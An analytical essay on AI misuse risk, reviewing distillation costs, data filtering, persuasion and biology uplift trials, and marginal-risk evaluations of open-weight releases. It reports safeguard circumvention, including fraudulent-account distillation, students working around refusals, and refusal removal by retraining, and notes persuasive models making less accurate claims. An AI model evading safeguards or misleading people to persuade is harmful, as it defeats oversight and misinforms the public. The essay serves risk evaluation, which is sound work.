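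Training data generated by another model is still cheap. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) used OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to generate 5,000 training conversations in which a model uses tools over several turns, and puts the cost at about $75. At the GPT-4 prices the paper quotes for an earlier project, the same amount of text would have cost about $1,000. The conversations cost 1.5 cents each, a little more than the cent or so for each of Alpaca's examples, but are much longer and more complicated. *PACT* (2026) reports spending about $100 on worked examples for teaching a small Qwen model to use tools, slightly more than half of it on a ChatGPT model that divided the examples into stages.

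Copying also lets a company avoid part of the cost of reinforcement learning. According to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American AI firms now use more than half of their computing resources for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Training another model on their models' answers gives it some of the resulting ability. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

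Copying a leading model takes far more data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic was reporting that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. An ordinary criminal couldn't copy a model this way, but can download the copy if the company that made it publishes the weights. Anthropic thinks such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is better treated as a plausible prediction than a finding, because Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors and the announcement includes no tests of whether the copies refuse harmful requests.

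Even at that scale, copying has limits. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, found that the practice has become mainstream in Chinese industry but can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that without it, China's lag behind the best American models could grow by a few months, to almost double the current three to six.

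A developer can also restrict training on its assistant's answers, but not the use of a method it has already published. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's new defences have cut the amount of data copiers collect by 90–99%, at a possible cost of 5–7% of its revenue, though Anthropic says the effect may not last. These defences don't protect open-weight assistants such as GPT-OSS-120B, because anyone can run them at home and train on their answers.

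The low price of copying an assistant, like the existence of rival assistants, is weak evidence of how much helpfulness research as a whole adds to misuse, because without that research there would have been no assistants to copy. LIMA's recipe is a better guide to what would have happened without the research. It suggests that training on examples written by people would have taken more work but still been quite affordable. The harder part would have been knowing that this was worth trying.

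### Knowledge missing from the base model

A misuser who tunes a base model cheaply gets an assistant that knows only what the base model knows. O'Brien and colleagues tested how hard it is to add knowledge that pretraining left out. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. The stricter of their two filters removed 8–9% of all documents, many of them harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about the removed biology and about as well on everything else.

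The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the missing subject, 400 times as much text as in LIMA's dataset. After 10,000 training steps, the models were still poor at the biology that had been filtered out. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid a competing safeguard that suppresses knowledge after a model has learned it.

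If training on biology papers couldn't fill the gap, a few thousand examples of polite, well-organized answers almost certainly wouldn't, because they teach biology much less directly. This supports the view that chat tuning brings out what a base model knows but can't easily supply what it doesn't, and it is more direct evidence than comparisons of style. A misuser therefore needs both a knowledgeable base model and a way to get useful answers from it, and the knowledge costs far more to add.

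However, the models in this experiment were small and weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues also didn't turn them into assistants, so the experiment measured the models' knowledge rather than how much they could help anyone. And 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' pretraining data, so a well-funded group might succeed with much more.

The filtered models could also answer questions about the missing biology when the relevant passage was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model may add little when someone can find the passage with a search tool, since they could read it themselves. That is true of an expert, but a novice might find the passage and not understand it. Helpfulness training makes a model better at explaining difficult text.

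Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can build a durable safeguard when it removes an entire field of science or engineering from the training data, but not when it targets simple tendencies such as toxicity or some narrower scientific topics. They also cite a study that found one filter ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and they consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from the closely related skills defenders need. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, likewise judge filtering more promising against help with weapons than against offensive text. Filtering does little to prevent fraud or propaganda, and someone can train a capable base model to help with those for the price of a used car.

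## Trials with human participants in persuasion and biology

Trials with human participants can measure what people achieve with a model's help, which test scores and ratings of answers don't. Propaganda is the easiest harm to test this way because it works by changing what readers believe, which a survey can measure. A biology trial has to stop at a written plan or use a safe substitute for the real task. Persuasion experiments also come closest to isolating the effect of training. One used a base model, and another gave models of very different sizes the same training.

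### Propaganda from a base model

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, used six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Iran or Russia. With few-shot prompting, they had davinci, the untuned version of GPT-3, write three articles on each of the same topics. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person said how far they agreed with the main claims of four of the articles without reading anything on those topics, then read an article on each of the other two topics and answered the same question.

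| What people had read on the topic | Share agreeing with the main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, after a fluent English speaker edited the prompt | 46.4% |
| The same, counting only the best article on each topic | 52.7% |

The base model had (43.5 − 24.4) / (47.4 − 24.4), or 83%, of the effect of the original propaganda. Editing the prompt raised this to 96%, and the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The figure in the last row is probably too high. Goldstein and colleagues picked the best articles by how readers had responded, so some of them presumably scored well by chance. A propagandist would also need to run their own survey to choose articles this way.

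The experiment didn't include a trained assistant, so it can't measure what helpfulness training adds. But if a base model already matches working propagandists, an assistant would have to beat them by a wide margin to make a single article much more persuasive. That is possible, since the propagandists' articles weren't very good. Only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy, and 52.4% thought they were well written. GPT-3's articles did at least as well on both measures.

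Prompting also took less skill here than it does for most tasks. The examples in the prompt were other propaganda articles, which a propagandist already has. Unlike URIAL's examples, they did not draw on helpfulness research, so the result fairly indicates what people could have done without that research. For propaganda articles, the share of would-be misusers who could prompt a base model well is probably higher than the one in ten assumed in the invented example, though researchers wrote the prompts in this study.

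The survey measured how persuasive each article was but not how much work it took to produce. An assistant that revises an article on request may save a propagandist a lot of time without making the result any more convincing. Goldstein and colleagues expect that being able to produce many articles easily will matter too, because a campaign could present one story in many different wordings.

### Persuasion in conversation

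*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes to a model trying to change their minds, and then rated it again. The effect is the difference in average agreement from a control group that had no such conversation, so the numbers aren't comparable with the shares in the propaganda study.

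To separate the effect of a model's size from that of its later training, the researchers trained open Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, ten times more pretraining compute was associated with a gain of 1.83 points. The gain was 1.59 points across all the models, including those that companies had trained in their own ways.

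Later training could matter more than that. The study included two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which the researchers took to be the same size and to differ only in post-training. The older version moved opinions by 8.6 points and the newer one by 11.8, and a direct comparison put the gap at 3.5 points. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase, pretraining would need

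10^(3.5 / 1.59) ≈ 160 times

as much computing to produce the same gain. The margin of error on the 1.59 allows anything from about 40 to nearly 2,000 times. This is the study's best evidence about general post-training, since OpenAI presumably wasn't trying to make GPT-4o better at changing British voters' minds. But both versions were already assistants, so the gap measures the effect of changing the post-training and leaves out the step from a base model to an assistant.

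Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. Training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no detectable effect (0.26 points). The other method used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model chose one. This added 2.32 points for the open models and raised the small Llama (8 billion parameters) from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Models from leading companies gained much less, 0.63 points on average.

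These gains are little evidence of what general helpfulness training adds. The models the study calls "base" had no persuasion training but had already learned to chat, so the study doesn't measure the difference between a true base model and a chat model. The reward model also picked the best of the persuading model's replies without changing the model itself, much as an expert might recognize the right answer among many samples. In principle, someone could also use it to choose among a base model's replies.

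Prompting made a similar difference. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models simply told to be persuasive, a gain of 27%. But the prompt was an instruction, and these models had learned to follow instructions. A base model might not have responded the same way, so the result doesn't show that a good prompt can replace training.

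The successful methods all put more factual claims into the conversation, and those claims tended to be less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's. The false claims themselves don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to make things up didn't significantly change how persuasive it was.

Helpfulness training could add most to propaganda in conversation. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more. Base models with the URIAL prompt did worst on follow-up requests, so GPT-3's success with single articles may not carry over to a long exchange. Hackenburg and colleagues could have checked this fairly easily by prompting some of the base Llama and Qwen models they started with to hold a conversation before tuning them.

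Paid participants may also be unusually patient. The researchers doubt that many people would willingly spend that long discussing politics with a chatbot. If few would, the extra persuasiveness of conversation matters less to a propagandist than the experiment suggests. Among those who did talk to GPT-4o, 36–42% of the effect remained a month later.

### Plans and written answers in biology

None of the biology trials used a base model. The earliest, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), had teams of three researchers at RAND play attackers in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two unnamed assistants from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Eight experts then scored the plans' feasibility from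 1 to 9.

Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with an assistant averaged 3.30. The 0.22-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and no plan was good enough to count as satisfactory. But Mouton and colleagues estimated that the study, with only 12 main teams, could have detected a difference of about one point and would have needed ten times as many teams to detect one of 0.22.

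Who was on a team mattered more than which tools it had. In one scenario, the researchers added three more teams with AI assistants. Two had little experience with biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last of all 15. The third was highly experienced with language models, and its plan ranked first, although fewer experts scored it and they didn't hold the discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores. Judging from its records, this team seems to have succeeded by reading scientific papers carefully, with little help from the assistant.

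The trial also partly measured the effects of harmlessness training. One of the assistants refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to searching the internet. Mouton and colleagues didn't test any model without safeguards, so their result can't show what a helpful-only model would have added.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students with GPT-4 used the standard version, which sometimes refused. Graders who did not know which participants had used the model scored written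 answers to five tasks on a 10-point scale.

GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although OpenAI noted that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only outcome tested. With about 25 people in each arm, the trial could detect only very large effects.

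The biologists' larger gain could be due to the removal of refusals, or to the biologists knowing more and asking more detailed questions. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the biologists', and some students spent a good deal of time trying to get around the safeguards. A group of students with the research version would have separated the two explanations. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that neither the RAND trial nor OpenAI's should count as conclusive and that both were more useful as guides to designing better trials.

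Newer models produced a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult biology questions and programming problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and mostly did one task each, with or without AI. Those using AI could choose among many models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

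The paper's headline is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. That number is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer, p / (1 − p), with and without AI. Novices without AI were right about 5% of the time, so

odds without AI: 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053

odds with AI: 4.16 × 0.053 = 0.219

accuracy with AI: 0.219 / 1.219 = 18%.

The reported accuracy was over 17%, about three and a half times the starting level. That is a rise of 12 or 13 percentage points, which is still large. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices' scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, while experts without AI scored 22.2%, though the experts had at most 30 minutes per question.

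The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. The novices seem to have ignored or changed good answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of the participants with AI reported no difficulty with safeguards, so refusals probably lowered these results less than those in the RAND trial.

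AI made no measurable difference on one long virology task, where people with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%. Both groups had received the main scientific paper they needed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage, but mistakes in the instructions and some refusals make the result hard to interpret. If they are right, much of an assistant's value to a novice comes from finding and selecting information. A base model without a search tool would be much worse at that, however well someone prompted it.

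Amazon's trial shows how easily a study's design can mix up a model's help with other influences. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), non-experts wrote plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group had a model from the start, another had only public tools, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. The study confirmed a material gain only for radiological weapons.

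Comparing the groups on the first day is a fair test of planning with the model. Comparing the third group's two days is a weaker test, because nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of any improvement could have come from having another day to think.

### Results from real laboratories

Writing a good answer is very different from carrying it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to work on five tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. A random half then had only the internet, while the others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous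 exchanges, were turned off.

The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial therefore found no evidence of a benefit, but so few people in either group succeeded that this is only weak evidence against one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The margin of error on the ratio of success rates extends to 2.62, so the data don't rule out an increase from 6.6% to about 17%.

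Other measures leaned towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

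*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with the same two arms but only ten participants. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 completed a common laboratory procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favor would still occur about 26% of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the success rates are a poor guide to what novices can do alone.

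### Why written and laboratory results differ

Novices gained a lot on a computer but little in the laboratory. Better models don't explain the difference, because both of the large trials used models from the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. But the tasks were very different. In a written test, a novice can hand in the model's answer, and many of the answers that Zhang and colleagues collected seem to have contained text written by a model. In a laboratory, the novice has to carry out the model's instructions by hand and notice when something looks wrong.

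Text seems to be a poor way to teach laboratory work. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because a video shows what careful work looks like. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Novices also had trouble recognizing bad advice. On one laboratory task, the models often gave wrong answers, and people using them asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Experts write the questions in most biology tests of models and use precise technical terms, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask. A model's test score can therefore overstate how much it will help a novice.

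Success in the laboratory also required many steps to go right, and the internet was a stronger alternative to AI there. More than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, whereas novices without AI answered only about 5% of the computer-based questions correctly. No tool could have multiplied the success rate for growing cells by three and a half, because the result would exceed 100%.

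Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review these trials in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. They conclude that AI currently helps more with digital than physical work, and they warn against comparing the estimates directly. They also cite a later analysis arguing that such trials understate the risk because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than most people assume. The high success rate at growing cells gives that argument some support, since Hong and colleagues had expected people without a teacher to find this difficult, but the very low completion rate for the full set of tasks counts against it.

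### Which comparisons the trials included

| Trial | Participants | Without AI | With AI | Base model included? | Open assistant included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues | 8,221 American readers | No article, or human propaganda | Articles by GPT-3 | Yes | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 British adults | No persuasive conversation | Conversation with one of 19 models | No | Yes |
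| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams of researchers | Internet | Internet and one of two assistants | No | Assistants not named |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists, 50 students | Internet | Internet and GPT-4 | No | No |
| Los Alamos pilot | 10 employees | Internet | Internet and ChatGPT o1 | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet | Internet and a choice of many models | No | Not as a separate arm |
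| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet | Internet and models from three companies | No | No |
| Gupta and colleagues | Non-experts | Public tools | A model, from the start or for revisions | No | No |

Every biology trial in the table compared AI with the internet or similar public tools, so it measured total uplift, from pretraining and later training together. To separate the two, let I be the success rate with only the internet, B the rate with a base model and N the rate with a new assistant. Then

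N − I = (B − I) + (N − B).

The last term is the contribution of post-training, which these trials can't determine because none of them measured B. On the computer-based tasks, for example, the novices' results rose from 5% to 17%. If the same novices would have reached 6% with a base model, post-training accounts for 11 of the 12 points. If they would have reached 14%, it accounts for 3. The 6% figure seems more likely for people from English and philosophy departments who have never prompted a base model, but it is still a guess.

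Total uplift roughly limits how much post-training can contribute. If having a base model is no worse than having only the internet, then N − B can't be larger than N − I. The laboratory trial therefore limits how much post-training could have helped its novices in mid-2025, even though it didn't test a base model. This limit is loose, because the trial couldn't rule out a gain of about 10 percentage points. It also might not hold if a base model wasted people's time or misled them. Participants with one of RAND's two assistants scored slightly lower than those with only the internet, though the difference was well within chance.

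### The missing experiment

A trial with four arms would answer most of these questions. People from the same population would attempt the same tasks with one of four sets of tools: the internet only, the internet and a base model, the internet and a rival open assistant, or the internet and the new assistant. The new assistant should be a helpful-only version, and the base model should be the one the developer made it from.

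*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends replacing the phrase "human uplift study" with a description of the exact comparison. A four-arm trial would allow several comparisons from the same data. The difference in success rate between the new release and the base model estimates the effect of post-training, and the difference between the new release and the rival assistant estimates what the new release adds. No trial can measure the remaining baseline, which is a world without the research.

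The base-model arm needs the most care because its result depends on who writes the prompts. Researchers could give half of the participants in this arm a published prompt in an ordinary chat window and have the other half write their own. The difference between the two halves' results would show how much of the assistant's advantage a shared prompt can remove.

Such a trial would be expensive in a laboratory. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p and q at the usual 5% threshold, each arm needs roughly

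n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

people. For 6% against 12%, that comes to about 350 people per arm, or 1,400 in all, more than nine times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. For a task on which the rates are 40% and 55%, about 170 per arm would do. Easier tasks, or a count of completed steps, would make the trial more affordable. However, a task that most people can do with only the internet is a poor stand-in for a difficult attack.

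Computer-based tasks can be tested with fewer participants because one person can use every tool. The non-science participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues alternated between two conditions, and a similar group could rotate among four, with different questions each time. The order would have to be random, because seeing how a good assistant answers may make someone better at prompting a base model afterward.

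A persuasion trial would be even cheaper. Novices could write articles or run conversations with each set of tools, and a survey company could recruit other people to respond to them. Goldstein and colleagues measured what researchers could get from GPT-3. Repeating their experiment with novices writing the prompts would show whether a base model is nearly as useful to an amateur propagandist as it was to the researchers.

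Safety also limits how large a biology trial should be. OpenAI kept its trial small partly because every participant learns something about dangerous biology, and each extra experimental group means teaching more people. Harmless substitute tasks and careful screening reduce this problem. A base model may have no safeguards of its own, so researchers would need to control access to it as strictly as OpenAI did with its research version of GPT-4.

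Outsiders can't run the four-arm trial on Anthropic's or OpenAI's leading models, because their base versions are private, but they could run it on Olmo 3. Adding separate arms for the versions before and after reinforcement learning would show whether chat tuning or the later training helps novices more. But Olmo is much weaker than the leading models, and the answer may depend on a model's ability. A trial involving Beam and its rival Kimi K3 provides part of the comparison between assistants for a stronger open model.

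## Comparisons with rival open models at the time of release

Companies that publish open-weight models already compare them with rival assistants, because they can't take a release back and must decide beforehand whether it will add to misuse. Some do this by estimating marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing tools. For an open-weight release, the most important of these tools are usually the best open assistants available that day.

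Those are trained assistants, mostly products of the same research, so the comparison leaves out most of what helpfulness training contributes. Let N be a misuser's chance of success with the new assistant and B the chance with its base model, and let R and B′ be the corresponding chances for the rival. Then

N − R = (B − B′) + [(N − B) − (R − B′)].

The square brackets contain only the difference between what post-training added to each model. In the invented example with 1,000 would-be misusers, people succeed 2.2% of the time on average with the base model, 6% with the existing assistant and 7% with the new one. If both assistants came from that base model, post-training added 3.8 points to the old one and 4.8 to the new one, but a company deciding on the release counts only the 1-point difference between them.

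### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the most that a skilled misuser with a computing budget in the millions of dollars could get out of it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). In biology, they compared the retrained model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open rivals: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

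The table gives the biology scores in percent. The tacit-knowledge test covers knowledge people usually gain only from experience or from others in the field. The long-form questions cover the stages of creating a biological threat. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench test whether a model can identify what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure.

| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
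|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss without refusals | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| gpt-oss fully retrained, with web browsing | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3 without refusals, with web browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |

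The released gpt-oss model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. The fully retrained version beat the best open rival by 1.1 points on tacit knowledge, 4.4 on ProtocolQA and 7.3 on TroubleshootingBench, but trailed by 5.3 points on the long-form questions. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but did not substantially advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

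The conclusion seems reasonable for the four tests as a whole, but the largest lead was on TroubleshootingBench, and it was statistically significant. The questions in that test come from procedures that experts have used themselves and that aren't available online. Novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had trouble recognizing bad advice, so a lead in finding mistakes may matter more to them than a lead in factual knowledge.

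The comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, because the rivals had neither the retraining nor web browsing. The two together added 8.7 points to the version of gpt-oss without refusals on tacit knowledge, 5.7 on ProtocolQA and 2.0 on TroubleshootingBench. With the same gains, R1 would have scored 77.4, 29.5 and 20.4, slightly ahead of gpt-oss on the first two but still 5.3 points behind on TroubleshootingBench. Stronger rivals would lower the marginal risk of gpt-oss, but they would also mean that misusers already had more dangerous tools than the scores suggest.

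SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four other tests on systems including the retrained gpt-oss and a search product apparently built on R1. The search product's results give some idea of how an open rival performs with web browsing. The retrained gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points higher than the search product on three of the tests and about 8 points lower on the virology test.

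OpenAI began the study with R1 as the main rival, but Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), these two models were capable enough that gpt-oss was no longer a significant advance. The scores only partly support this. Kimi K2 reduced gpt-oss's lead on tacit knowledge from 7.0 points to 1.1, but R1 was still the strongest rival at finding laboratory mistakes, so the newer models did not change that comparison.

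In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model only with o3, so this half of the study estimates its ability but not its marginal risk over open rivals. The model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking challenges, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought a well-resourced group might manage that many on its own copy of some software, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

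METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement but did not consider whether the release was a good idea. OpenAI adopted nine of its 17 recommendations. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for its "High" capability level, which in biology means meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. OpenAI told METR that it had thresholds for this level but did not share them. The comparison with rivals has a similar weakness, since Wallace and colleagues give no numerical threshold for a substantial advance, so outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

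### Reflection AI's trial of Beam

In November 2026, Reflection AI reported a trial that compared what people could do with its model Beam and with an open rival, Kimi K3. The 20 participants had no background in science or technology and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. They had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous biology laboratory task, using only the model. An expert scored each plan against 14 criteria.

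| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56, about 85% of the group's combined total. Without this person, the group's mean would have been about 1.1. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and Reflection AI concluded only that neither model gives novices material help.

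A result that isn't significant doesn't establish that two models are equal. Only three people scored above zero, and three people can't be split between two groups more evenly than two to one. Identical models could easily produce this result, but so could very different ones. If Beam gave each novice a 20% chance of writing a plan as good as the best one, twice the rate in the Kimi K3 group, there would still be an 11% chance (0.8^10) that none of ten novices would write one. Even a true rate of 26% would produce no such plan in about 5% of trials.

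Showing that a new model adds little takes a much larger trial. Let p be the success rate with the rival and d the largest increase the company would accept. If the two models are in fact equal, a trial with an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of d, at a one-sided 5% threshold, needs roughly

n = 12.4 × p(1 − p) / d²

people in each group. For p = 10% and d = 5 percentage points, n is about 445. With ten people in each group, the trial could rule out only an increase of about 33 points.

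The medians aren't very reassuring, because harm depends on the few people who succeed and not on the typical novice. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it couldn't measure how much either model helped. The many zeros suggest that most novices make no progress in five hours, but a real attacker could take far longer, and the teams in RAND's trial had seven weeks.

Refusals may have lowered Beam's scores too. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Reflection AI doesn't mention removing Beam's refusals for the trial. If it left them in, the trial partly measured a safeguard that someone determined to misuse the model would remove. OpenAI's study is stronger in this respect because it tested gpt-oss without refusals.

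The trial was one of several reasons for rating Beam's risk as "Limited" in biology, the same rating it received for chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The rating means a model does not materially shift the balance between attack and defense or expand the threats people face, compared with similar open-weight models. Reflection AI also compared Beam with 12 open models on biology tests. Beam came eighth on two tests of general biology and eleventh on two tasks that involved designing DNA sequences with software tools. It came first on a test about human pathogens, with 61.0% against 60.7% for the runner-up, GLM-5.2.

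All 13 models scored much higher on the pathogen test than the human experts' reference score of 31%. A model can therefore have expert-level knowledge of a dangerous subject and still be rated "Limited", provided that its rivals have that knowledge too. One of the 12 rivals was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released after comparing it with R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and which fifteen months later was part of the baseline for another developer's release.

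### What withholding a model can prevent

The reason to compare a model with its rivals is that a misuser can use them instead. Someone who can't get Beam can download Kimi K3, so withholding Beam prevents only the misuse that Kimi K3 isn't good enough for. If the two are equally useful, withholding Beam deprives honest users of a model and protects almost nobody. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models.

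Comparing the new assistant with the base model would overstate how much misuse the company can prevent. In the invented example, the assistant adds 48 successes a year over the base model, but keeping it private would prevent at most 10.

This reasoning requires an accurate estimate of what the alternatives offer. Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still don't systematically compare new models with existing ones. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that the comparison requires a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. Test scores may also miss differences that matter to misusers. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models with equal scores could differ in how easy they are to run or retrain. A model that runs on cheaper equipment could add to misuse even if it is no more capable than its rivals, because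 more people could use it.

### Ten releases that all pass

The main objection is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. In the invented example, the new assistant raises a misuser's chance of success from 6% to 7%. Suppose it is the first of ten releases by different companies, each raising that chance by another percentage point. Each company publishes its model if it raises the chance by no more than 1.5 points over the best model already available.

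| Release | Chance of success | Points added to the previous best | Points added to the original 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8% | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 11% | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 16% | 1 | 10 |

All ten models pass the comparison. If 1,000 people make an attempt each year, the number who succeed rises from 60 to 160, although no company has added more than 10. The baseline never falls because nobody can withdraw a published model.

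Wallace and colleagues said they put more weight on the comparison with existing tools because there are no effective controls after release. But rivals' models can't be recalled either, which is also a reason to worry about the total risk. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could push open models to dangerous levels without any clear jump along the way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also cautions that small increases can add up to a substantial one even if each looks acceptable, and describes estimates of marginal risk as complex and dependent on context.

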